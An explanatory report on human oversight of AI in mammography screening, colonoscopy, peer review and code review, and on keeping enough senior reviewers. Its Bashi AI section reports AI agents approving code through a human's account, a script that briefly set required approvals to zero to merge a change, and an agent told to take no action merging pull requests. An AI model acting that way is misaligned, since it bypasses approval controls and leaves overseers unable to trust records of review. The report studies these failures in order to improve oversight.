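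The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them. Radiologists found 68 in situ cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue) in the AI group and 45 in the other. Hernström and colleagues found that about half of the increase was in high-grade cancers and none was in the lowest grade, so needless diagnoses are less of a concern.

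MASAI also chose cases differently from the 1,000-case example. The risk score measures how suspicious an examination looks to the AI, not how unsure the AI is. A cancer that the AI overlooks gets a low score, so only one radiologist reads it. In earlier research that Lång and colleagues cite, only 45% of interval cancers scored 10. The other 55% would have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rule, although some were probably not visible on the mammogram.

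### What MASAI leaves open about experience

Sixteen radiologists read the mammograms. Fourteen had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and 12 read at least 5,000 examinations a year. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone, which excluded one person. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the same people worked in both groups.

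The trial therefore shows that one experienced radiologist with the AI can do the work of two on most mammograms, but not that a trainee with the AI could. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) notes that results could differ with less experienced radiologists. Lång and colleagues point to research in which less experienced readers raised more false alarms, and expect hospitals will have to revise the qualification for reading alone with AI.

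In the AI group, the trial changed both the number of readers and the help they received, so we can't tell how much the marks contributed or whether a single radiologist would have done as well without them. The trial also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists corrected.

### Before or after the reviewer's own judgement

MASAI's radiologists knew the risk score when they first looked at the images. Lång and colleagues chose this deliberately, hoping to make use of automation bias. They expected a high score to make radiologists miss fewer cancers and a low score to make them raise fewer false alarms. Because false alarms did not increase, they concluded that the bias had done no apparent harm. Interval cancers, which are a better test of that, did not increase either. But Lång and colleagues warned that radiologists could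 come to rely on the AI too much over time.

In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results, and the AI acted as a third reader. Any examination above a set risk score went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement did better than the conventional one. It still requires a second radiologist, but the AI can't influence the radiologists' first judgement.

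People who answer first often stick to their answers even when the AI correctly contradicts them, as in the experiments that *Beyond AI advice* covers. This is a problem if a junior has the final say, but it could be useful if every disagreement goes to a senior.

Suppose the 1,000 cases have yes-or-no answers and the junior, working alone, gets 75% right, whether or not the AI is right. The junior and the AI will disagree on 300 cases, which include 75 of the AI's 100 errors. If seniors read only those 300 cases, at their usual rates, the total correct will be about 933. That is as good as having seniors read everything, with less than a third of the reads.

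The calculation is optimistic because people and AIs often find the same cases hard. If the juniors were still right on 750 cases but on only 50 of the AI's errors, the total would be 921. They would also have to work through every case from scratch. Still, much is lost when juniors see the AI's answer first. In the example, they object to only 15 of its errors, but they might have disagreed with 50 or 75 had they answered alone.

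An organisation that uses the AI's confidence to select cases still has to decide whether to show it to reviewers. It can send the least confident answers to seniors without telling them why. If reviewers see the figure, they may be less willing to correct an answer that is confidently wrong. In the Nottingham mammography experiment, low suspicion scores may have stopped readers from raising false alarms on normal mammograms, but a low score could reassure them just as much when the mammogram shows cancer. Neither MASAI nor ScreenTrustCAD compared the same arrangement with and without visible scores, so they don't show which is better.

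### When the AI withholds its answer

Some AI systems give no answer when they are unsure. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's willingness to take the advice they do get. They asked 455 people recruited online to make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their choice.

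Roughly half of the participants received AI advice on every decision. The others were told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and they saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
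|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves highly on financial skill | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The two groups responded differently, and the difference was statistically significant. The fall among people with lower self-ratings could be chance.

Withholding advice seems to have stopped the self-rated experts from losing interest in it. When the AI always advised, the rate at which they accepted its advice after a wrong first answer fell from 57% early in the experiment to 41% later. When the AI sometimes withheld advice, that rate rose from 61% to 67%. The self-rated experts also found the task less mentally demanding with the selective AI. Wolczynski and colleagues think this explains the result, but they estimate that the reduced effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, much less than the 15-point difference in the table.

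People's beliefs about their own skill predicted how they responded to advice, but their measured accuracy before seeing it did not. A reviewer who feels like an expert may still perform worse than the AI, as the trained tutors who checked GPT-4's verdicts did. An organisation therefore can't use a reviewer's confidence to decide both how to present the AI's advice and who gets the final say.

The AI's advice in this experiment was always sound, so the researchers couldn't measure whether people also became more willing to accept bad advice. They also withheld advice at random, whereas a system that withholds its least confident answers would leave people to decide some of the hardest cases alone. In the 1,000-case example, the AI is still right on 140 of its 200 least confident answers. A junior who would get fewer than 140 of those 200 cases right alone would do better to copy the AI, so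 withholding the answer makes most sense if the case goes to a senior.

### Asking for one judgement instead of a full review

A senior reviewer doesn't always have to review a whole case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) develops a statistical rule for deciding which parts of a case to ask a person about. It tests the rule on peer review, using about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

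A language model scored each paper on ten criteria, such as originality and the rigour of its evidence. The rule then selected a few criteria for humans to judge. A second statistical model combined the human and AI scores to predict the average overall score that the paper's reviewers had given it.

In its simplest form, the rule gives each criterion a value of:

*β*² × *σ*²

Here *σ*² is the variance in the human judgement that the AI's scores don't predict, and *β* is how strongly that unpredicted part affects the overall score. Suppose people's views on a paper's presentation are hard to predict (*σ*² = 4) but barely affect the overall score (*β* = 0.1), while their views on its evidence are easier to predict (*σ*² = 1) but affect it more (*β* = 0.5). The values are 0.04 for presentation and 0.25 for evidence, so the organisation should ask about the evidence.

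In the test, asking people about the criteria on which the AI was most likely to disagree with them worked less well than the full rule, because it ignored how much each disagreement mattered. Choosing criteria by importance alone also did worse than the full rule.

When GPT-5-mini predicted the overall score directly, it was off by 1.91 points on average. A statistical model that used its ten separate scores was off by about 0.7. Adding one well-chosen human judgement reduced the error to less than 0.55. With two or three, the predictions were about as good as those from a full set of human judgements. Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores were less accurate, needed four or five to reach that level.

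Asking about the same criteria for every paper worked better than choosing different criteria for each one. Tan and colleagues attribute this to having too few papers to learn the more complicated rule reliably. A smaller organisation would probably have the same problem.

A language model extracted the human judgements from finished reviews, so no reviewer answered the selected questions. The task was to predict the scores in those same reviews. The test therefore shows how few judgements are enough to predict a reviewer's score, not whether the reviewer was right about the paper. Making 20% to 30% of the judgements may also take more than 20% to 30% of the time, because someone who judges only the evidence may still have to read most of the paper.

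### What EU law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. The European Commission's *Article 26* doesn't define competence or require the overseer to be more accurate than the AI, and it lets organisations decide how to use their own staff for oversight. They could presumably let juniors escalate cases to seniors, but someone would need the authority to act on a doubtful case.

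This requirement does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before these dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

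Organisations already have a broader duty, which the same regulation weakened, to take measures to develop their staff's AI literacy. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

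## Assigning reviewers to AI-written code

Software teams assign code reviews every day, and AI now produces more code than many of their senior engineers can read. "Junior" and "senior" are usually job titles rather than measures of reviewing skill. A senior engineer may be worse than a current AI at spotting a common coding mistake but be the only person who knows that a customer's billing depends on one odd-looking line.

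### How a change reaches users

A team keeps the official version of its code on the main branch of a shared repository. An engineer or an AI agent edits a separate copy, then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edits into the main branch. Automated checks build the program and run its tests. A reviewer reads the diff (the lines added and removed) and approves the change, asks for revisions or rejects it. Once the change has the required approvals and passes its checks, someone merges it, and the team later releases the new version to users.

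Tests catch some errors before anyone reads the change, a check that has no equivalent in reading a scan. But tests catch only the kinds of error somebody thought to test for.

Unlike a radiologist correcting a diagnosis, a code reviewer can send a change back to its author without supplying the right answer. The correction rate therefore depends mostly on how often the reviewer notices faults, and a mistaken objection usually wastes time instead of making correct code wrong.

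Teams can often undo a bad change quickly, but only after they notice it. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used security software OpenSSL. It entered the code in 2011 and nobody noticed it for years, during which attackers could steal passwords and credit card details. A reviewer may approve thousands more changes before anyone learns that an earlier one was faulty.

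A reviewer's knowledge of the particular system matters as much as general skill. A change can be well written and pass every test, yet break a rule that appears nowhere in the code, such as how an insurer divides a premium when a policy starts mid-year.

### When juniors produce twice as much

Suppose a team has six junior engineers and two seniors, and each senior can review 10 changes a day. Without AI, the juniors submit a total of 18 changes a day, so the seniors can review them all. With AI, the juniors submit 36, and the seniors can review only 20 of them, or 56%. To review everything at the same pace, the team would need 3.6 seniors.

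How the two seniors use their time then makes a large difference. Over ten working days the juniors submit 360 changes. Suppose 40 of these contain one serious fault each, and a senior reading at the normal pace notices half of the faults. Suppose also that the team can pick out the riskiest third of the changes, and that this third contains 30 of the 40 faults.

| What the seniors do | Changes read, of 360 | Faults noticed, of 40 |
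|---|---|---|
| Read 20 a day, chosen at random | 200 | about 11 |
| Read all 36 a day in the same total time | 360 | about 11 |
| Read the riskiest 12 a day and 8 of the others | 200 | about 17 |
| Read all 36 a day at the normal pace, with 3.6 seniors | 360 | 20 |

The second row assumes that the share of faults the seniors notice is proportional to the time they spend on each change. This row is the most likely to mislead a manager, because every change has a senior's approval but the seniors notice no more faults than if they had left 16 changes a day unread.

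### Does the work move to senior engineers?

Xu and colleagues looked for this effect in open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change but a small group of core developers does much of the reviewing. They used the launch of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, as a natural experiment, because its limited preview in June 2021 officially supported only five programming languages. They compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned projects written mainly in those languages with 1,095 written in others, before and after the launch. They also followed 1,699 individual contributors and counted the most active 25% as core developers.

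Activity in the supported languages grew, mostly because of less experienced contributors. The least active quarter of contributors made 43.5% more commits (saved sets of edits) than expected from the comparison group. Core developers made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. Contributors also revised their pull requests 2.4% more after submitting them, which suggests the first versions were a little further from what the projects would accept.

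Each core developer reviewed only about 10 more pull requests a year, on top of the 166 they already reviewed. By the same estimates, each made 164 fewer commits a year. Ten more reviews can hardly explain that drop, so something else probably reduced their coding too.

The study also couldn't identify who had used Copilot. In its main comparison, the difference in reviewing between core developers and everyone else was significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The Copilot of 2021 suggested code while a person typed, so the results are weak evidence about agents that write whole changes.

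Recent growth has been much larger. In March 2026, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that code output per engineer at Anthropic had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic's customers complained that reviewers were skimming many pull requests instead of reading them carefully. Anthropic was announcing a code review product, so it had a reason to stress the problem.

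*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of merged, agent-written code became more common in public projects on GitHub, a site where many teams store and review code. The share of these pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones.

Agarwal and colleagues found that AI agents' pull requests get either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the change. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. If the AI outperforms the developer who set it to work, that developer's review may add very little.

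### The Amazon dispute

One obvious response is to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted work by less senior ones. In March 2026, reports that Amazon had adopted such a rule led to a public dispute.

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note for engineers in Amazon's online retail business. The note referred to a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Amazon's website and app had gone down for nearly six hours that month. According to the newspaper, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell added in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes.

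Amazon responded that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied that junior and mid-level engineers needed senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *'Proceed with caution'*.

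Later coverage added details but did not settle the question. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cited a Financial Times report that someone had deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from the meeting document before the meeting. CNBC had reported that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day programme in which engineers needed two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems.

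Amazon's denial concerned requirements for engineers using AI tools, so it doesn't rule out a two-review rule for everyone who works on certain systems. The public record doesn't show whether the narrower sign-off rule ever existed.

### Would a senior sign-off rule work?

The argument for such a rule is that a junior who accepts code they couldn't have written is a weak check on it. Someone who can spot the faults has to read the change, and the rule specifies who. The rule would also slow juniors down, which might be useful if they are submitting more code than the team can handle.

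The main difficulty is capacity. In the example above, the rule would leave another 160 changes waiting after ten working days. The seniors would probably respond by reading faster, and the team would end up in the second row of the table.

Whether someone used AI is also a poor guide to risk. Under the reported rule, a junior who used AI to correct the spelling on a help page would need a senior's approval, but a senior who used it to rewrite the payment system would not. The rule would be hard to enforce, too. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), an audit of code changes at the London startup Bashi AI, found explicit signs of AI use on only 229 of the 657 merged pull requests that appeared to involve agents. Whether those signs were present depended on how people had set up their tools.

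A senior engineer from another team may also know less about a system than a junior who has worked on it for a year. If Amazon's account is right, the rule might not have prevented its one AI-related incident, which began with bad advice rather than AI-written code.

Senior sign-off still makes sense for a few critical systems, or for a few weeks after a series of outages. Requiring it permanently for all AI-assisted work by juniors would use up seniors' time on changes that hardly need their review.

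### Sorting changes by risk

A team can instead base how much review a change gets on how much harm it could do. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, explains how the team behind Anthropic's coding agent does this. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code.

Before a pull request opens, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the diff. More agents then look for bugs, others vote on whether each bug is real, and a separate review covers security. A classifier estimates the risk and sets the number of human approvers at zero, one or two. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the system, lists billing and the program that installs updates among the parts of the code that always need a person. Anthropic's employees use a new version before the public does, and the team can quickly withdraw a faulty one.

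From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges had doubled and the reverted share had fallen by 40%, the number of reverted pull requests would still have risen by 20%.

This is a company's account of its own practice, with tools it also sells. Claude may have improved during those months, so we can't credit the whole fall to the review system. Reverts also reflect only the faults that people noticed, and a flaw like Heartbleed wouldn't have been found by September.

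In March, Anthropic described approval as "still a human call". By October, the Claude Code team let some changes through with no human approver and wanted most changes to need no more than one person. That person could be the author, and might be a less capable reviewer than the AI.

Requiring two reviewers doesn't necessarily solve this. In the break-even calculation, each hypothetical junior notices 15% of the AI's errors, so two would together notice about 28% if they worked independently, compared with 50% for one senior. Rules about the number of approvers, such as those a team can set for each part of its code with Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, are therefore most useful when they also specify who should approve.

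The language-learning company Duolingo also sorts its changes, using a bot that assesses the risk of each pull request (Deitke, 2026, *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI*). The time to merge a change fell from 18 hours to 12, and Deitke reported no increase in defects. The company combined the bot with training for its engineers, so the effect of sorting alone is unclear. These figures, like Anthropic's, come from the company itself.

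Sorting creates a new risk that a dangerous change that looks harmless will get no human reader. Mammograms with misleadingly low AI scores posed a similar problem in the MASAI trial, although a radiologist still read those. Reading a random sample of the changes rated low-risk, like the eight a day in the example, can reveal such mistakes, but only slowly. The two seniors would notice only one or two faults in that sample every ten working days, so they might need months to tell whether the sorting was getting worse.

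### What seniors should read

AI reviewers are already good at finding common mistakes, so senior reviewers are most useful where the AI lacks knowledge. Zietsman (2026) tested where that happens by planting one bug in each of several short programs and asking AI models to review them without a separate description of what the programs were supposed to do.

The first five bugs were textbook errors, such as a leap-year calculation that ignored the rule for century years. Claude found all five bugs in each of its five attempts.

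The next five programs were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. Claude caught the errors in three of them every time, and the error in another in four out of five attempts. The fifth program estimated interest rates between known points along a straight line, but bond markets use a different curve. In all five attempts, Claude judged this code correct and raised an unrelated concern about the order of the data.

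A third experiment tested four AI tools on five more bugs of this kind. The table shows how often each tool found the bug in five attempts.

| What the program handled | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gas-trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
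| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel program had swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30. In all five attempts, Claude stated that the swapped figures were the official rule, which would probably have reassured an engineer who didn't know the rule.

These experiments were tiny, and newer models may know more of the conventions. Zietsman chose bugs to test the idea that AI reviewers lack outside knowledge, so the results don't show how often such bugs occur in real code. No people took part. A senior programmer with no experience of aviation might well have approved the fuel program too, while a pilot who had never written code could have seen that the numbers were wrong.

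For changes that depend on a rule outside the code, such as a tax calculation or a safety limit, the best reviewer is whoever knows the rule. That person should start with what the change is supposed to do and whether the tests check for that, and leave most of the search for routine coding errors to the AI.

Senior reviewers can also write the rule down. In the first version of Zietsman's second experiment, the descriptions inside the programs accidentally stated the conventions, which gave Claude something to compare the code with. Tests written for the planted bugs caught all 15, though the person who wrote them had the advantage of knowing where the bugs were. A senior has to turn a rule into a test only once, and the test then checks every later change.

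The two engineers Manji surveyed at Bashi AI made a similar distinction. They found review most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values. One of them ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automated checks had passed. They found that re-approving an unchanged diff after a routine update added little. These are only two people, and they were answering their manager's questions.

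A second AI model can find some of what the first one missed, as Gemini did with the fuel reserves. In paddo's own projects, models from other companies reviewed changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of the 51 reviews found a serious bug. The figures are rough, since 12 of the 29 concerned one large change, and engineers had edited some of the code between the two reviews. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, so someone still has to reject the false alarms, as with CriticGPT. A second model also doesn't help when no model has access to the relevant rule, as with the one about diagnosis codes.

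Good AI reviewers may make people less careful. OpenAI runs AI review on all its internal pull requests, and 80% of reactions to it have been positive. But in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz names over-reliance by developers as one of the risks.

### When the record overstates senior review

A company with a sensible review rule and perfect records may still not know whether a senior reviewer read the code. Bashi AI, a credit-analysis software company with three engineers, was preparing for an outside audit of its controls. One of the engineers, the technical lead Manji, ran many AI agents at once through a personal GitHub account.

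From 3 October 2026, GitHub would merge a change into the main branch only if its automated tests had passed and an account other than the author's had approved it. Over the next two weeks, all 263 merges met both conditions, not counting routine updates by a bot. But Manji found that in 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. In 57 of the 71, the change itself also carried signs of AI authorship, although GitHub showed it as one engineer's work approved by another.

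A person may still have reviewed some of those 71 changes. Manji made some of the decisions and had an agent pass them on, but left others to the agents and kept no record of which were which.

The remaining 192 merges had an approval from one of the other two engineers' accounts, but that doesn't prove a person read the code closely. One of the engineers explained that AI agents read the diff and drafted the review, and the engineer then checked their findings and made the decision. Someone who works this way can reject an agent's false alarms but may never see the problems it overlooked.

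Approvals can also hide a reviewer's doubts. The same engineer approved two changes on condition that someone first fixed a misleading figure. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

The agents could switch off the rule because the lead's account had permission to change it. On 29 September, before the stricter period began, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the setting ten seconds later. Written instructions were also an unreliable safeguard. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests.

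Bashi AI is one very small company, and Manji both ran and studied the process. But any team whose agents use people's accounts could have the same problem. If such a team estimated its seniors' capacity from the number of approvals under their names, the estimate would be far too high, and the team might then let juniors submit even more.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals that named people give from accounts no agent can use. Only people should be able to change the approval settings. On GitHub, a team can do part of this with a file that lists the people responsible for the code. The file could also help direct each change to someone who knows that part of the system. Bashi AI had not yet made these changes three days after the audit period ended.

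Separate accounts would show that a person approved a change, but not how carefully they read it. To find that out, the team would have to plant known faults among ordinary changes.

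## Keeping enough senior reviewers

Sending the hardest cases to senior reviewers works only while there are enough of them. The argument that AI will cause a shortage has four steps:

1. Overseeing an AI takes people who are better than it at the task.
2. People become that good by doing years of junior work.
3. AI is taking over that work, or changing it so that people learn less from it.
4. Fewer people will therefore become senior, and too few will be left to oversee the AI as today's seniors retire.

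People can sometimes oversee an AI that is better than them overall. The raters in the DeepMind fact-checking study did worse than the AI on most sentences, but still improved its results on the ones where its confidence was lowest. However, identifying those sentences takes reliable answers, and for many tasks only experts can supply them. An organisation therefore needs some, but not all, of its reviewers to be better than the AI on the cases it gets wrong.

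Some junior work builds more skill than other work, so the effect of AI on juniors' skill depends on which parts it takes over. A trainee who reads a thousand normal chest X-rays learns what normal looks like, but a programmer who copies the same setting into a hundred files learns very little.

AI could reduce the supply of senior reviewers in three ways. Experts could lose their skills, which is called deskilling. Novices could rely on AI so heavily that they never acquire those skills. And employers could hire fewer novices.

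### Deskilling among experienced doctors

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Because the clinics were in a trial, the AI was on some days and off others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the three months before the AI was introduced with the three months after. It left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, when doctors were still getting used to the AI.

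The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without the AI fell by six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain the fall.

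Doctors also found adenomas less often with the AI on than they had before it was introduced, although that smaller drop could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with unaided doctors who had already become worse at working without it. But something else may have reduced detection after the AI was introduced, whether it was on or off.

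Workload is one possible explanation for the fall in detection. After Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI professor Venet Osmani pointed out that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. They acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain why detection fell most at the clinics where it had been highest.

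Osmani doubted that such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the study's leaders, attributed the fall partly to over-reliance on the AI. A doctor who has become less attentive may recover quickly, but one who can no longer recognise a growth would need retraining.

Two other studies found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of an AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

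| Group | Before | With the AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided results changed significantly, but the experienced doctors' figures are still compatible with a true fall of about five points. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months of practice between the first and last stages, which could have hidden a decline.

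Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who had stopped using the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Both results could be right if an AI makes doctors less vigilant only while they are using it regularly. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) counts somewhat against this explanation. The study covered a Japanese hospital that had the AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. Detection in the rooms without it did not decline, and the doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving. But this was a single hospital, and three years of ordinary practice could also have masked some deskilling.

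Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore possible but unproven. The doctors in all three studies still had to steer the camera and examine the bowel themselves. An expert who only approves finished reports or programs gets much less practice, so these results may understate the risk for such experts.

### Novices who never acquire the skill

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less when an AI helps them. They asked 52 programmers to do two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. A random half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The quiz focused on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts, because people need these skills to oversee AI-written code.

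In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (Anthropic, 2026), programmers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

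Scores also varied widely with how people used the AI.

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had the AI write all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on the AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
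| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Programmers who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher. But the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked more questions may already have been keener to learn. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar link in an experiment with logic puzzles, where people developed less skill when the AI's help replaced their own reasoning.

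The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up over months of work. Although the participants were new to Trio, more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and people new to programming might respond differently. Anthropic expects AI agents, which do more of the work than this assistant did, to have a larger effect on learning.

Colonoscopy training provides some evidence in the other direction. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with an AI and three who had trained without one. In each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. With only three doctors in each group, the difference could easily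 reflect the individual doctors rather than their training, even though the study covered 6,000 patients.

If both results are right, the kind of help the AI gave may explain the difference. The colonoscopy AI marks a spot, and the trainee still has to look at it and decide what it is, so the trainee can learn from each mark. The coding assistant could provide a finished answer that the programmer never had to understand.

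### Fewer junior jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. It found no evidence of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

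The 19% is a gap between two groups of young workers, so it doesn't mean that AI eliminated a fifth of junior jobs. Anything else that reduced junior hiring mainly in the AI-exposed occupations would produce the same gap.

SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that in customer service, one of the exposed occupations, employment of the youngest workers fell while that of older workers stayed fairly stable or grew. In the same kind of work, AI assistance most improved the results of novices, so making novices more productive evidently doesn't guarantee that employers will hire more of them.

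According to SIEPR, other researchers have found similar negative effects on the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022.

These findings cover young workers in general, though, not specifically those in jobs that train future reviewers. Hiring fewer people at call centres has little effect on the supply of radiologists, but a similar fall in junior programming jobs could leave software companies short of senior reviewers some years later.

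### How many juniors a team of 40 needs

Suppose an organisation needs 40 senior reviewers and 10% of them leave each year, so it has to replace four a year. If only half of its trainees eventually become senior, it must take on eight juniors a year. If training takes five years, about 40 people will be in training at any time, or somewhat fewer if those who won't qualify leave early. In general:

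new juniors per year = seniors needed × share leaving each year / share of trainees who qualify

Multiplying the result by the years of training gives the number in training.

| Assumptions | New juniors per year | People in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 | 40 |
| Only a third of trainees qualify | 12 | 60 |
| 15% of seniors leave each year | 12 | 60 |
| Training takes seven years | 8 | 56 |
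| The organisation needs 44% fewer seniors | 4 or 5 | about 22 |

The last row uses the reduction in radiologists' reading workload from the MASAI trial. Better sorting of cases can therefore offset a shortage of senior reviewers, but it also leaves trainees with fewer cases to practise on.

The share of reviewers who qualify depends on the AI as well as the training, because each better model raises the standard that both trainees and existing seniors must meet.

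A cut in hiring takes years to reduce the number of senior reviewers. If the organisation halves its intake to four a year, it will still have 40 seniors five years later, because earlier trainees keep qualifying. After that, only two people a year qualify, and by the tenth year about 32 seniors remain. If the organisation notices the problem then and goes back to hiring eight a year, the first of them will need five years to qualify, and by that time only about 27 seniors will be left.

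An employer that stops training junior reviewers saves money immediately. It can also try to hire senior reviewers from employers that still train them, so each employer has a reason to leave the training to others.

### Keeping people in practice

The colonoscopy studies don't show that regular work without AI is enough to maintain skill. After they started using AI, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, and detection fell in those colonoscopies. Working without AI can also lead to worse results for the people affected. Practising on old cases with known outcomes avoids that problem.

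Employers also need to test people without AI, because assisted work can hide how much they have learned. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, and checked which of them reached two international contests that ban AI. A programmer who uses AI to practise more can produce assisted work as good as that of one who uses it to avoid practising, but the one who practises seems more likely to qualify for the contests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns that current data on AI use mostly reflect skills people already have, so a failure to develop new ones could go unnoticed. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes auditing doctors' unassisted skill, but cites no test of whether this would make patients safer.

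Asking trainees to judge each case before they see the AI's answer could give them practice reasoning for themselves during ordinary work. They would also get quick feedback whenever the AI disagreed, although some of it would be wrong. This seems sensible, but none of these studies randomly assigned people to answer first and then measured their unassisted skill months later.

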